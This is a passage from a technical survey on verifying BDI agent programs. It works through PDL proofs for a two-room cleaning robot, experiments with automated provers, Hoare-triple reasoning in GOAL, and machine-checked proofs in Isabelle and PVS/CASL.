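Keeping plans inside the brackets is no longer enough when a program contains rules for revising them, as full 3APL programs may. Such a rule applies when the agent has a certain plan, holds certain beliefs, and cannot execute the next step of the plan. Alechina gives an example for a cleaning robot whose `moveR` may leave it where it was:

```
charge <- room1 | {slowR; charge}
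```

The example assumes that `charge` works only in room 2. If the robot is still in room 1 with only `charge` left in its plan, it replaces the plan with one that first moves right by a slow but reliable action. Because this rule depends on what remains of the plan, it may apply to one robot but not to another with the same beliefs and goals.

The extended logic therefore has a formula P^κ π, which is true if the agent currently has the plan π for the goal κ, and a formula Pε, which is true if it has no plan. A flag x marks exceptional states, such as the state after an attempt at an impossible action. If the revision rule j replaces the plan πⱼ by πⱼ′ under the belief condition βⱼ, and δpⱼ is the step of applying it, the two axioms for the rule are

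```
x ∧ P^κ π_j ∧ f_b(β_j) ∧ ψ       →  ⟨[δp_j]⟩(¬x ∧ P^κ π_j′ ∧ ψ)      (ψ contains neither x nor plan formulas)
¬x ∨ ¬P^κ π_j ∨ ¬f_b(β_j)        →  [δp_j]⊥
```

In an exceptional state, every action and test leads back to the same state, so the steps left over from the failed plan can run without effect, and then δpⱼ installs the new plan. Likewise, when an action achieves the goal for which the agent adopted the plan, the plan disappears, the flag x becomes true, and any remaining steps do nothing.

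Because plans are now part of the state, the axioms can also rule out actions that are not the next step of the current plan. Outside exceptional states, P^κ π → [α]⊥ holds for every action α that is not the first step of π. In the model, a robot in room 1 can therefore no longer perform `moveR` just because its precondition holds.

The program expression is a loop over two kinds of block: a planning rule followed by its plan, and a revision rule followed by the revised plan. Alechina states a correspondence theorem for an agent with one plan at a time, under which the expression picks out exactly those paths in a model that correspond to an execution of the program. She lists two complications for verification: the plans now have to be encoded for the theorem prover, and properties that should hold all along a path, including in the middle of a plan, need their own encoding.

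## Deriving a property from the axioms

With vac as the expression for one cycle and A1 to A5 as the axioms, a claim about the cleaning agent becomes a formula that we can try to derive. Alechina and colleagues state two theorems about the cleaning goals:

```
start → [vac³](Bclean1 ∧ Bclean2)
start → ⟨vac³⟩(Bclean1 ∧ Bclean2)
```

Here, start is short for Broom1 ∧ Bbattery ∧ Gclean1 ∧ Gclean2. They use a theorem prover for the proofs, but the box theorem's proof is short enough to do by hand.

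### Every run of three cycles

By the PDL axiom for sequence, [vac³]φ is equivalent to [vac][vac][vac]φ, so we can take one cycle at a time. For a single cycle, the axioms for choice, sequence and tests turn [vac]φ into three conditions, one for each planning rule:

```
room-1 rule:      Gclean1 ∧ Bbattery → ( (Broom1 → [suck]φ)   ∧ (¬Broom1 → [moveL][suck]φ) )
room-2 rule:      Gclean2 ∧ Bbattery → ( (Broom2 → [suck]φ)   ∧ (¬Broom2 → [moveR][suck]φ) )
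recharging rule:  ¬Bbattery          → ( (Broom2 → [charge]φ) ∧ (¬Broom2 → [moveR][charge]φ) )
```

To prove that a state description implies [vac]φ, we have to prove all three conditions from that description. If a rule cannot fire in that state, the left side of its condition is false, so the condition holds. We also need a standard inference rule of PDL: if φ → ψ is a theorem, then so is [ρ]φ → [ρ]ψ. This lets us attach the next step to the result of the previous one.

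The proof uses four intermediate states. P1 and P2 arise if the agent cleans room 1 first, and Q1 and Q2 arise if it cleans room 2 first.

```
P1   =  Broom1 ∧ ¬Bbattery ∧ Bclean1 ∧ Gclean2
P2   =  Broom2 ∧  Bbattery ∧ Bclean1 ∧ Gclean2
Q1   =  Broom2 ∧ ¬Bbattery ∧ Gclean1 ∧ Bclean2
Q2   =  Broom2 ∧  Bbattery ∧ Gclean1 ∧ Bclean2
done =  Bclean1 ∧ Bclean2
```

In the first cycle, the battery is charged, so the recharging rule cannot fire, but either cleaning rule can.

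```
1   start → [suck]P1
        A3 for suck in room 1, with Φ = Broom1 ∧ Gclean2
2   start → [moveR](Broom2 ∧ Bbattery ∧ Gclean1 ∧ Gclean2)
        A3 for moveR, with Φ = Bbattery ∧ Gclean1 ∧ Gclean2
3   Broom2 ∧ Bbattery ∧ Gclean1 ∧ Gclean2 → [suck]Q1
        A3 for suck in room 2, with Φ = Broom2 ∧ Gclean1
4   start → [vac](P1 ∨ Q1)
        from 1, 2 and 3
```

Line 4 also uses the domain axiom ¬(Broom1 ∧ Broom2). The start description includes Broom1 but doesn't mention room 2, and we need ¬Broom2 to know that the room-2 rule takes its second branch.

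In the second cycle the battery is flat, which excludes both cleaning rules.

```
5   P1 → [moveR](Broom2 ∧ ¬Bbattery ∧ Bclean1 ∧ Gclean2)
        A3 for moveR, with Φ = ¬Bbattery ∧ Bclean1 ∧ Gclean2
6   Broom2 ∧ ¬Bbattery ∧ Bclean1 ∧ Gclean2 → [charge]P2
        A3 for charge, with Φ = Broom2 ∧ Bclean1 ∧ Gclean2
7   P1 → [vac]P2
        from 5 and 6
8   Q1 → [charge]Q2
        A3 for charge, with Φ = Broom2 ∧ Gclean1 ∧ Bclean2
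9   Q1 → [vac]Q2
        from 8
```

In the third cycle the agent cleans the remaining room.

```
10  P2 → [suck](done ∧ ¬Bbattery)
        A3 for suck in room 2, with Φ = Bclean1
11  P2 → [vac](done ∧ ¬Bbattery)
        from 10 and A1
12  Q2 → [moveL](Broom1 ∧ Bbattery ∧ Bclean2)
        A3 for moveL, with Φ = Bbattery ∧ Bclean2
13  Broom1 ∧ Bbattery ∧ Bclean2 → [suck](done ∧ ¬Bbattery)
        A3 for suck in room 1, with Φ = Bclean2
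14  Q2 → [vac](done ∧ ¬Bbattery)
        from 12, 13 and A1
15  start → [vac³]done
        from 4, 7, 9, 11 and 14
```

Lines 11 and 14 depend on A1. In P2 the battery is charged, so only the absence of the goal `clean1` prevents the room-1 rule from firing. That goal does not appear in P2, but Bclean1 does, and A1 lets us derive ¬Gclean1 from it. Without A1 we could not exclude a third cycle in which the agent cleans room 1 again.

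The proof uses nine instances of A3, together with A1 and the domain axioms. It does not use A4 or A5, so it does not show that any action can be carried out.

### At least one run of three cycles

The theorem with ⟨vac³⟩ requires A5, because we have to show that a run exists. On the other hand, we can choose which run. If a precondition of an action holds, A5 says that the action has a run and A3 gives its result, so together they yield

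f_b(prec_j) ∧ Φ → ⟨α⟩(f_b(post_j) ∧ Φ)

We can apply this to lines 1, 5, 6 and 10, which describe the run `suck`, `moveR`, `charge`, `suck`. In each cycle the rule's tests are true, and a run of one rule's program is also a run of vac. This gives start → ⟨vac³⟩done, but the derivation doesn't cover what happens if the agent cleans room 2 first.

The ⟨vac³⟩ theorem can therefore be proved even for a program with a serious bug. Suppose the programmer forgets `moveL` in the second branch of the room-1 rule, so that the plan is `suck` in either room. An agent that cleans room 1 first still succeeds. An agent that cleans room 2 first recharges there, fires the room-1 rule, and cleans room 2 again. It repeats this forever because it never moves left, so it never cleans room 1. The ⟨vac³⟩ theorem is still true of this program, but the [vac³] theorem is false, and an attempt to prove it fails at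 line 14.

The ⟨⟩ form is the weak kind of liveness that Alechina and colleagues use. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) expresses the stronger kind as "eventually good", or as "eventually the agent believes good" when the property concerns the agent's own decisions. For the cleaning agent, the stronger kind would require every run to eventually reach a state in which done is true. The agent with the missing `moveL` does not have this property.

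### Claims about runs that do not exist

The box theorem has a weakness of its own, which shows up if we let the agent continue. After three cycles both rooms are clean and the battery is flat. The recharging rule has no goal condition, so it fires once more. The agent then has a full battery and no goals, and no rule applies:

```
16  done ∧ ¬Bbattery → [vac](done ∧ Bbattery)
        A3 for charge, preceded by moveR if the agent is in room 1
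17  done ∧ Bbattery → [vac]⊥
        A1 gives ¬Gclean1 and ¬Gclean2, so all three rules are excluded
18  start → [vac⁵]⊥
        from 15 (with ¬Bbattery kept from 11 and 14), 16 and 17
```

The agent stops after four rule applications, so vac⁵ has no runs from the start state. Since ⊥ implies every formula, line 18 lets us derive [vac⁵]φ for any φ. For example, we can prove that both rooms are clean after five cycles, and also that both are dirty. These claims are vacuously true, like [charge]φ at the start, and do not make the logic inconsistent.

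The mistake is easy to notice here because 5 is a strange number to choose, but a mistake in the program is harder to notice. Suppose somebody types `-battery` instead of `battery` in both preconditions of `suck`. The battery is full at the start, so by A4 the agent cannot use `suck`. Both cleaning plans end with `suck`, so neither can finish, and the recharging rule doesn't apply. The program has no complete cycle, so start → [vac³]done is still a theorem. A verifier who proved only the box theorem would wrongly report that the agent always cleans both rooms.

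The ⟨vac³⟩ theorem is false of this program, so trying to prove both theorems would expose the error. The abbreviation ⟨[ρ]⟩φ from the later logics combines the two statements. In the 2008 version, Alechina and colleagues also wrote the axiom for actions with ⟨[α]⟩, so that one axiom covers both A3 and A5.

Even the combined formula doesn't cover runs that get stuck, such as one where the altered agent adopts its room-2 plan on a flat battery. But the derivation can show whether such runs exist. In the proof above, whenever the agent performs an action, the left side of the A3 instance contains the action's precondition, so A5 also applies at that point and no plan can block. A rule can also fire in each of the states start, P1, P2, Q1 and Q2. So if the agent keeps taking steps while it can, every run of the original program reaches done.

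For the altered agent, the same derivation needs an extra line in the second cycle. From P1, the altered room-2 rule leads to `moveR` and then `suck` with a flat battery. A3 does not cover this case because no precondition of `suck` holds, so we can complete the proof only with A4, which gives [suck]⊥. When a proof of a box formula depends on A4 in this way, someone should check whether a plan has blocked at that step.

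### Any number of cycles

Both theorems about vac³ concern a fixed number of cycles. The third property that Alechina and colleagues prove has no such limit:

Gclean1 → [vac⁺](Bclean1 ∨ Gclean1)

If an agent has the goal of cleaning room 1, then after any number of cycles it either still has that goal or believes it has achieved it. This property has been called a version of blind commitment.

The method used for vac³ does not work for vac\*. The PDL axiom for repetition turns [vac\*]φ into φ ∧ [vac][vac\*]φ. We can deal with the first [vac] as before, but every unfolding leaves another [vac\*]. A derivation has to be finite, so we need a single argument that covers every round. The induction axiom provides one if we can find an invariant, a formula I for which I → [vac]I is a theorem.

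The antecedent Gclean1 is not an invariant, because the agent drops the goal when it cleans room 1. The formula on the right, Bclean1 ∨ Gclean1, is one. We can show this by checking that each action preserves it:

| Action | Why Bclean1 ∨ Gclean1 still holds afterwards |
|---|---|
| `moveR`, `moveL`, `charge` | No postcondition mentions `clean1`, so A3 applies with Φ = Bclean1 ∨ Gclean1 |
| `suck` in room 1 | A3 gives Bclean1 |
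| `suck` in room 2 | The postcondition mentions only `clean2` and `battery`, so A3 applies with Φ = Bclean1 ∨ Gclean1 |
| Any action whose preconditions all fail | A4: the action has no run |

Since vac consists of these four actions and tests, which change nothing, one cycle also preserves the formula. Below, I stands for Bclean1 ∨ Gclean1.

```
1   I → [vac]I               from the table
2   [vac*](I → [vac]I)       because line 1 is a theorem, it holds after any number of cycles
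3   I → [vac*]I              from 2, by the induction axiom
4   I → [vac][vac*]I         from 1 and 3
5   Gclean1 → [vac⁺]I        from 4, since Gclean1 implies I and vac⁺ is vac; vac*
```

The table does not include the planning rules, so any other program built from the same four actions would have the same property. That includes the program with the missing `moveL`, which keeps its goal forever, so an agent can be committed in this sense without ever achieving anything.

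The property depends on which actions the agent has. Suppose we add an action `spill` that removes the belief `clean1`. The agent could clean room 1, drop the goal, and then perform `spill`. It would then have neither the belief nor the goal, since no action in SimpleAPL restores a goal. The row for `spill` would fail, and if a planning rule used the action, the theorem could fail too.

We were lucky that the formula we wanted to prove was itself an invariant. Consider the claim that the agent never runs out of goals while a room is still dirty:

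[vac\*]((Bclean1 ∧ Bclean2) ∨ Gclean1 ∨ Gclean2)

This is true in the start state, but one cycle does not always preserve the formula inside the brackets. In a state where room 1 is dirty and the agent has a charged battery and the goal `clean2` but not `clean1`, the formula holds because of `clean2`. If the agent then cleans room 2, it has no goals left and room 1 is still dirty. The agent never reaches such a state from its start state, but the axioms allow it, so the induction fails.

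We can fix this by proving a stronger formula, (Bclean1 ∨ Gclean1) ∧ (Bclean2 ∨ Gclean2), which excludes the troublesome state and implies the formula we wanted. The argument in the table, applied to each room, shows that it is an invariant. We can also use it to prove a result about success without counting cycles. If no rule can fire, the battery must be charged and both goals must be gone, so by the invariant both rooms are clean. This holds whichever room the agent starts in and whether or not its battery is charged at the start.

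In a proof by hand, a person has to think of the stronger formula, because the axioms don't suggest it. When an induction fails, we cannot tell from the failure whether the claim is false or the invariant is too weak. For a propositional agent, this search for an invariant can be avoided. Alechina and colleagues describe their logics as decidable, which means that some procedure can settle every formula without being given an invariant. An invariant is also always available in principle, namely the disjunction of all the states that the agent can reach between cycles. The cleaning agent has only eight such states, but listing them requires exploring the agent's states, which is what the state-graph method does.

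### The prover experiments

Alechina and colleagues used two existing provers, MSPASS and PDL-TABLEAU. MSPASS translates modal formulas into first-order logic, in which each action becomes a relation between states. It then adds the negation of the formula to be proved and searches for a contradiction. First-order logic cannot in general express the star operator, which means "any number of steps", so they used MSPASS only for properties without the star and PDL-TABLEAU for those with it.

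They published the MSPASS input for the ⟨vac³⟩ theorem. It has eight premises: four instances of A3 and four premises based on A5, one of each for every action in the run that cleans room 1 first. The theorem follows, with the expression for vac written out three times. The input includes the inner brackets that are missing from the printed formula for vac. They found the verification "virtually instantaneous" using the web interface to MSPASS.

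That timing is for the easier of the two vac³ theorems. The eight premises include nothing about the result of `moveL`, or about `moveR` with a charged battery, so they are not enough to prove the [vac³] theorem. To prove that theorem, we also need the five instances of A3 for the run that starts with room 2, as well as A1 and the domain axioms. Alechina and colleagues report that the provers can prove it too, but give neither the input nor the time taken.

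For blind commitment they supplied the invariant themselves. They split the proof in two to simplify the PDL-TABLEAU input. They first used MSPASS to prove that one cycle preserves Bclean1 ∨ Gclean1, then used PDL-TABLEAU to prove the property with the star. They describe the MSPASS result as a lemma for this second proof, but the published PDL-TABLEAU input lists only facts about single actions, not the lemma.

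The inputs were all written by hand, and some of the premises do not match the program. In one premise of the PDL-TABLEAU input, an agent that believes room 1 is clean and uses `suck` in room 2 ends up with the goal `clean1`. This must be a mistake for the belief `clean1`. It does not affect the result, because blind commitment allows either. But if we added the correct premise along with A1 and A5, we could derive a contradiction from P2, a state that the agent actually reaches, and then prove anything about that state. The inputs also allow `charge` only in room 2, although the action specification requires only a flat battery. This does not affect the theorems either, because the agent's rules never lead it to charge in room 1. A prover guarantees only that the conclusion follows from the premises, so errors like these can go unnoticed.

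### Generating the premises automatically

An automatic translation would avoid typing errors, and Alechina and colleagues sketch a naive one. Most of the axioms are easy to generate. The translator writes one instance of A1 and A2 for each literal in the program, one of A4 for each action, and one of A5 for each precondition.

The difficulty is A3, because somebody has to choose Φ. In the proof of the [vac³] theorem we chose it by following the run and keeping whatever the next step would need. A translator that cannot look ahead has to provide for every state, so it uses every complete description of the beliefs and goals that the action leaves alone. For the cleaning agent, the count is as follows:

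- The agent is in one of two rooms, given the domain axioms.
- It believes or does not believe each of `clean1`, `clean2` and `battery`, which makes 2 × 2³ = 16 belief states.
- It has or does not have each of the two goals, which makes 16 × 2² = 64 combined states.

Alechina and colleagues conclude that the naive translation requires 64 instances of A3 for every action, but this is an upper limit. A1 rules out 28 of the 64 states, those in which the agent has a goal it believes is achieved. Φ may also vary only in what neither the precondition nor the postcondition fixes, so 32 instances are enough for `moveR` and 8 for `suck`. The bigger problem is how fast the number of states grows. With ten rooms instead of two, there are 10 × 2 × 2¹⁰ × 2¹⁰ states, or about 21 million.

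Its developers say this approach "more or less reduces the theorem proving task to a model-checking task". The instances of A3 amount to a table that gives the resulting state for each state and action, while A4 and A5 determine which actions are possible. This table describes the same transitions a model checker would explore. The prover therefore gains no advantage from working with axioms, because the translator has replaced the general law with a list of its cases.

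They name two ways to reduce the number of instances but try neither. One is an approach similar to slicing, which removes the parts of a program that cannot affect the property in question. Their input for the commitment lemma shows how much this can remove. It has only eight premises about the effects of actions, and none mentions whether room 2 is clean, because the lemma is only about room 1.

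The other is a more compact way to express what stays the same, as researchers have developed for the situation calculus, a first-order language for reasoning about actions. The idea is to describe the changes to each fact separately, instead of describing whole states. The agent believes `battery` after an action, for example, if the action was `charge`, or if it believed `battery` before and the action was not `suck`. In PDL we can get a similar effect by using A3 with a single fact as Φ, as in

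Broom1 ∧ Bclean2 → [moveR]Bclean2

`moveR` has ten such instances, because each of the three beliefs and two goals needs one instance for when it is true and one for when it is false. These contain as much information as the 32 instances with complete descriptions, because [α]φ and [α]ψ together imply [α](φ ∧ ψ). Each new fact now adds two instances for an action that does not affect it, instead of doubling the number of instances. The prover still has to combine the facts during its search, and in the worst case it may have to consider as many combinations as the naive translation lists.

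## Proofs in richer logics and with proof assistants

The PDL proofs above use a fixed, finite list of propositions, and their formulas describe only runs that end. They therefore can't express the claim that every run of the cleaning agent eventually makes both rooms clean, or the claim that the same program would work in a house with any number of rooms. The logic of the agent language GOAL can express claims like the first, because it adds statements about whole runs. The Cognitive Agents Specification Language (CASL) can express the second, because it adds quantifiers over rooms, agents and programs. In both cases people have to supply much of the proof, and researchers have turned to proof assistants, in which a user builds a proof and the machine checks every step.

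### An agent without plans

*Agent Programming with Declarative Goals* (de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues, 2002) introduced GOAL and a method for proving programs correct. The same four authors returned to the method in *A verification framework for agent programming with declarative goals* (2007).

A GOAL agent stores beliefs and goals but no plans. Its program is a set of conditional actions of the form `χ → do(a)`, which means the agent may perform `a` when its beliefs and goals satisfy the condition `χ`. `Bφ` is true if `φ` follows from the belief base in classical logic. This definition suits an agent that contains a complete reasoner. If its belief base includes `allclean ↔ clean1 ∧ clean2`, the agent believes `allclean` as soon as it believes that both rooms are clean, so the bug where the goal never goes away cannot occur.

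An agent that has the goal φ also has as a goal every consequence of φ that it doesn't yet believe. But separate goals don't combine. An agent may want to be at home and want to be at the cinema without wanting to be in both places at once. The difference matters if we add the action `spill`, which removes the belief `clean1`, and an agent cleans room 1 and then spills something there. If the agent has the single goal `clean1 ∧ clean2`, it gets the goal `clean1` back, because the conjunction is still a goal. If `clean1` and `clean2` are separate goals, the agent drops `clean1` when it cleans room 1 and doesn't get it back after the spill.

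We can write the cleaning agent in GOAL as follows:

```
b1   Broom1 ∧ Bbattery ∧ Gclean1              → do(suck)
b2   Broom2 ∧ Bbattery ∧ Gclean2              → do(suck)
b3   Broom1 ∧ Bbattery ∧ Gclean2 ∧ ¬Gclean1   → do(moveR)
b4   Broom2 ∧ Bbattery ∧ Gclean1 ∧ ¬Gclean2   → do(moveL)
b5   Broom1 ∧ ¬Bbattery                       → do(moveR)
b6   Broom2 ∧ ¬Bbattery                       → do(charge)
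```

A run is an infinite sequence in which the agent tries one conditional action after another. If the condition is false or the action is impossible, the run continues from the same state. De Boer and colleagues consider only fair runs, in which every conditional action is tried infinitely often.

### Working through one triple

The basic statement of the logic is a Hoare triple {φ} b {ψ}, which means that if φ holds and the agent tries b, then ψ holds afterwards. If b is impossible, ψ must hold in the unchanged state. The PDL box, by contrast, is trivially true when the action is impossible. When the battery is flat, [suck]Bclean1 is therefore true, but {¬Bbattery} suck {Bclean1} is false if the agent doesn't already believe that room 1 is clean.

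The user has to specify when each action is possible, what it changes and what it leaves alone, but only for beliefs. The rules of GOAL take care of the goals. Let us prove that b1 leads from the start description to P1, the state from the earlier proof in which room 1 is clean, the battery is flat and `clean2` is still a goal:

```
1   {Broom1 ∧ Bbattery} suck {Bclean1 ∧ ¬Bbattery}   effect axiom, from the user
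2   {Broom1} suck {Broom1}                           frame axiom, from the user
3   {Broom1 ∧ ¬Bclean2} suck {¬Bclean2}              frame axiom, from the user
4   {Gclean2} suck {Bclean2 ∨ Gclean2}               persistence of goals, a rule of GOAL
5   {Broom1 ∧ Gclean2} suck {Gclean2}                from 3 and 4, since Gclean2 → ¬Bclean2
6   {start} suck {P1}                                from 1, 2 and 5
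7   {start} b1 {P1}                                  rule for conditional actions
```

Line 4 is a one-step form of the blind commitment in the earlier proof. GOAL builds this commitment into every agent by default. Line 3 rules out the possibility that `suck` in room 1 achieves `clean2` by accident, so the goal must remain.

The rule in line 7 applies to any conditional action χ → do(a). To prove {φ} χ → do(a) {ψ}, we need {φ ∧ χ} a {ψ} for the case where the condition holds, and (φ ∧ ¬χ) → ψ for the case where it doesn't and the agent stays as it is. Here start implies the condition of b1, so the second case cannot arise.

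### From triples to whole runs

A triple describes one step. De Boer and colleagues prove two theorems for deriving statements about whole runs from sets of triples. "φ unless ψ" means that once φ holds, it keeps holding until ψ does, if ψ ever does. An agent satisfies this exactly when {φ ∧ ¬ψ} b {φ ∨ ψ} holds for every conditional action b in its program. "φ ensures ψ" also means that ψ will eventually hold once φ does. To prove this, it is enough to show that those triples hold and that {φ ∧ ¬ψ} b {ψ} holds for at least one conditional action b.

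The argument for the second theorem relies on fairness. As long as ψ is false, φ stays true, and the agent eventually tries b. It cannot find b impossible, because that would imply ψ, which is false in that state. So the agent performs b, and ψ holds.

For the cleaning agent, four such steps suffice:

```
start                                     ensures   P1                                        by b1
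P1                                        ensures   Broom2 ∧ ¬Bbattery ∧ Bclean1 ∧ Gclean2    by b5
Broom2 ∧ ¬Bbattery ∧ Bclean1 ∧ Gclean2    ensures   P2                                        by b6
P2                                        ensures   done                                      by b2
```

Each step requires six triples to show that no conditional action does harm and one to show progress, so there are 28 in all. Most are easy, since only one conditional action applies in each state and the others change nothing. Chaining the steps gives "start leads to done", which means both rooms eventually become clean in every fair run. This is a liveness property in Alpern and Schneider's sense, and we have proved it from the program text without listing any runs.

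The theorem is false without the conditions ¬Gclean1 in b3 and ¬Gclean2 in b4. The agent could alternate between moving right and left forever, trying b1 only in room 2 and b2 only in room 1. This run would be fair, because every conditional action would be tried infinitely often, but the agent would never clean anything. In SimpleAPL the plans prevented this, because an agent that had moved to a room to clean it had `suck` as its next step. The attempted proof fails immediately for the program without these conditions, since b3 leads out of start without reaching P1.

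These theorems cover only certain kinds of temporal property. In *A verification logic for goal agents*, Hindriks addressed the larger problem of finding a logic that fully characterises agent programs.

### A false step in a published proof

De Boer and colleagues use the example of an agent that buys two books from an online shop. The agent goes to the shop's main page, searches for a book and puts it in the cart. This opens the cart page, where the agent pays. It may pay for the books separately or together. The correctness proof has seven "ensures" steps. The 2002 paper discusses one in detail and leaves the others to the reader.

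The last step is false for the program as printed. It begins on the cart page, with every book the agent still wants already in the cart, and is meant to end with both books bought. But the rule for going to the main page also applies there, because the agent still has its goals. If the agent follows that rule, it stays on the main page forever and buys nothing more, because it can search there only for books that are not in the cart, it can pay only on the cart page, and no rule takes it back. Fairness doesn't prevent this, since the agent may try the rule for the main page before it tries to pay.

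The program is easy to repair by having the agent return to the main page only for a book that is not yet in the cart. Paying is then the only action left once the cart is complete. The general theory still holds, because it requires a triple for the action of going to the main page, and that triple is false without the added condition. But a proof on paper doesn't force anyone to check every triple.

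### GOAL in Isabelle

With a proof assistant, the user does have to check them. Jensen, Hindriks and Villadsen, in *On using Theorem Proving for Cognitive Agent-oriented Programming* (2021), proposed using Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant for higher-order logic whose small trusted kernel checks every proof. They argued that agent programs suit this approach because they are short and use high-level concepts, while proofs about large conventional programs often take too much effort. Their first formalisation, about 400 lines long, defined beliefs and goals and proved the basic laws about them sound, which took around 80 lines.

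Jensen, in *Machine-checked Verification of Cognitive Agents* (2022), extended this to the whole framework in around 2,400 lines. The formalisation starts with propositional logic and adds belief and goal bases, actions, fair runs, Hoare triples and temporal formulas, each built on the last. Jensen proves in it that the rules for triples are sound and that triples imply the "unless" and "ensures" properties. Jensen reports soundness proofs for each of the proof systems but not the completeness results of de Boer and colleagues.

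The machine-checked rules correct at least one error in the printed ones. GOAL has an action drop(φ), which removes every goal that implies φ. De Boer and colleagues allow the persistence rule, used in line 4 above, for every action except drop(φ) when φ is the goal in question. But drop(⊤) removes all goals, because every formula implies ⊤. The printed rule would let us prove that the goal `clean2` survives drop(⊤) unless the agent has achieved it. Jensen's version excludes all `drop` actions.

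Jensen also stores goals differently. In the original definition the goal base contains all subgoals, which makes it infinite. He keeps a finite list and computes the subgoals from it when needed. This gives the intended result in the `spill` example, whereas the original rule for updating goals only removes them and so never restores `clean1`. It also changes the effect of `drop`. If an agent with the goal clean1 ∧ clean2 drops `clean1`, it keeps `clean2` as a goal under the original definition but loses both under Jensen's.

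Jensen also guards against bad premises, like the mistyped one in the PDL experiments, by requiring the user to prove that some way of updating beliefs satisfies all the triples given for the agent's actions. This rules out contradictory triples, but not consistent triples that describe the wrong program.

Jensen verified an agent that starts in a drop zone, goes to a room, walks up to a block, picks it up, returns and puts it down. The agent has five actions, only one of which is useful in any state. Jensen proves in five steps, one for each action, that the initial state leads to the agent believing it has collected the block. The file has about 1,100 lines and takes around a minute to load, although Jensen expects that optimisation would reduce this to a few seconds. He describes such proofs as "quite tedious" to do by hand, because Isabelle's automation is not designed for such structures.

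The block-fetching agent is a simplified version of a real GOAL program, and translating the code into logic is still manual. *Towards Verifying a Blocks World for Teams GOAL Agent* (Jensen, 2021) describes a method for this translation. It is difficult because GOAL programmers usually leave the effects of actions out of the action definitions. For example, the definition of `goTo` in this program has an empty postcondition, and the agent learns where it is from its percepts. To obtain an effect axiom for `goTo`, Jensen has to find the code that handles the relevant percepts and mark it as belonging to that action. The user then adds the frame axioms by hand.

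The translation also relies on the strong assumptions that only the agent acts, that every action has one possible outcome and takes no time, and that the agent knows the complete initial state. In the simulator, an agent cannot see a block before entering the room, so Jensen wrote the blocks' positions into the agent's initial beliefs. The framework also does not cover communication between agents.

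A theorem about fair runs may also fail to apply to running code. By default, the GOAL interpreter picks the first rule that applies, so a later rule never runs if an earlier one always applies. Jensen's agent avoids this problem because its rules are mutually exclusive.

### Any number of rooms

Jensen remarks that the propositional version of the GOAL framework resembles model checking, since both explore the agent's possible states, and that a real advantage might come only from a richer logic. *The Cognitive Agents Specification Language and Verification Environment for Multiagent Systems* (Shapiro, Lespérance and Levesque, 2002) describes CASL, which has such a logic, and CASLve, an environment for proving properties of CASL specifications in the proof assistant PVS.

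CASL uses the situation calculus. A situation is a snapshot of the world at some point in its history, S₀ is the actual initial situation, and do(a, s) is the situation that results from performing a in s. For each changeable fact the user writes one successor state axiom, which gives the exact conditions under which the fact holds after an action. Leaving aside which agent performs the action, the cleaning domain needs three:

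```
IN(r, do(a, s))      ↔   a = goto(r) ∨ ( IN(r, s) ∧ ¬∃r′ a = goto(r′) )
CLEAN(r, do(a, s))   ↔   ( a = suck ∧ IN(r, s) ) ∨ CLEAN(r, s)
BATTERY(do(a, s))    ↔   a = charge ∨ ( BATTERY(s) ∧ a ≠ suck )
```

Since r is a variable, the same three axioms describe any number of rooms, even if that number is unspecified, whereas a propositional description grows with every room. The user adds axioms stating when actions are possible, what holds in the initial state, and that actions with different names or arguments are different.

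Proofs about all situations use induction. To show that the agent is always in exactly one room, we assume that this is true initially and check that each action preserves it. After goto(r) the agent is in r, and it is in no other room r′, because goto(r) and goto(r′) are different actions. Any other action leaves the agent's location unchanged. The argument has the same form as the invariant proof for two rooms, but it doesn't depend on the number of rooms.

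CASL treats knowledge as a relation between situations instead of a stored set. K(agt, s′, s) means that in situation s the agent thinks s′ might be the actual situation, and the agent knows φ if φ holds in every such s′. A successor state axiom for K describes how the agent's knowledge grows when another agent informs it of something. A similar relation for goals picks out the futures in which everything the agent wants comes true. Wooldridge and Ciancarini called possible-worlds definitions of this kind ungrounded. The axioms determine K, so the designer of a CASL specification doesn't have to find it in a running program, but the resulting theorem is about the specification. Jensen and colleagues object that the work stayed mostly at the level of specifications and didn't connect well with agent programming.

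A specification also has to describe what the agents do. CASL does this in ConGolog, a language with the usual sequences, conditionals and loops, along with nondeterministic choice, concurrency with priorities, and interrupts. Its semantics is defined by two predicates. The first holds when a program can take a step from one situation to another, leaving a given program still to run, and the second holds when a program may stop.

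Higher-order logic makes the encoding much simpler. "The agent knows φ" takes a formula as its argument. In first-order logic, Shapiro and colleagues would have to treat formulas as objects and write a long list of axioms for substituting terms in them. In PVS, they can represent φ as a function from situations to truth values and substitute by applying the function. They represent programs as a data type, so theorems can quantify over programs too.

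One such theorem is that all bounded-loop programs terminate. A `for` loop in CASL is bounded because it runs through a finite list, whereas a `while` loop has no built-in limit on its number of iterations. Termination needs a separate proof because box formulas don't establish it. Shapiro and colleagues prove the theorem once and can then apply it to any bounded-loop program, or to a bounded-loop part of a larger program.

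They intended CASLve to provide a library of such lemmas, but the user still has to decide which lemma to apply and what to prove by induction. PVS has built-in strategies for common patterns of proof and lets users add their own. In 2002 strategies specific to CASL were still planned, including regression, which replaces a question about a later situation with an equivalent question about an earlier one. By the second axiom above, CLEAN(r, do(suck, S₀)) reduces to IN(r, S₀) ∨ CLEAN(r, S₀), which one can look up in the description of the initial state. Shapiro's doctoral thesis, *Specifying and verifying multiagent systems using the cognitive agents specification language (CASL)*, added a framework for verifying programs part by part and proved properties of three multiagent systems.

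### Proofs about every program in a language

The termination theorem covers a whole class of programs. Some properties hold for every program in an agent language because they follow from the operational semantics alone. One example is the SimpleAPL law Bp → ¬Gp. The language requires the initial configuration to satisfy it. Only actions change beliefs or goals, and the rule for actions removes every goal that the new beliefs satisfy. By induction on the number of steps, the law holds in every configuration of every SimpleAPL program, whatever its planning rules. The persistence of goals in GOAL also follows from the semantics alone, but it concerns one step at a time.

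Bordini and Moreira (2004), in *Proving BDI properties of agent-oriented programming languages*, applied this kind of reasoning to AgentSpeak(L), a language that Rao based on the BDI model. They wanted to know how far its agents conform to the theory behind that model. The philosopher Michael Bratman had argued that it is irrational to intend something while believing one will not do it, but not irrational to intend it without believing one will succeed. Rao and Georgeff turned this asymmetry thesis into nine principles about belief, desire and intention, and Bordini and Moreira checked each one against AgentSpeak(L).

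They first had to define the three words for an AgentSpeak(L) agent, which they did in terms of the configurations in the operational semantics. As in SimpleAPL, this avoids the problem of ungrounded logics.

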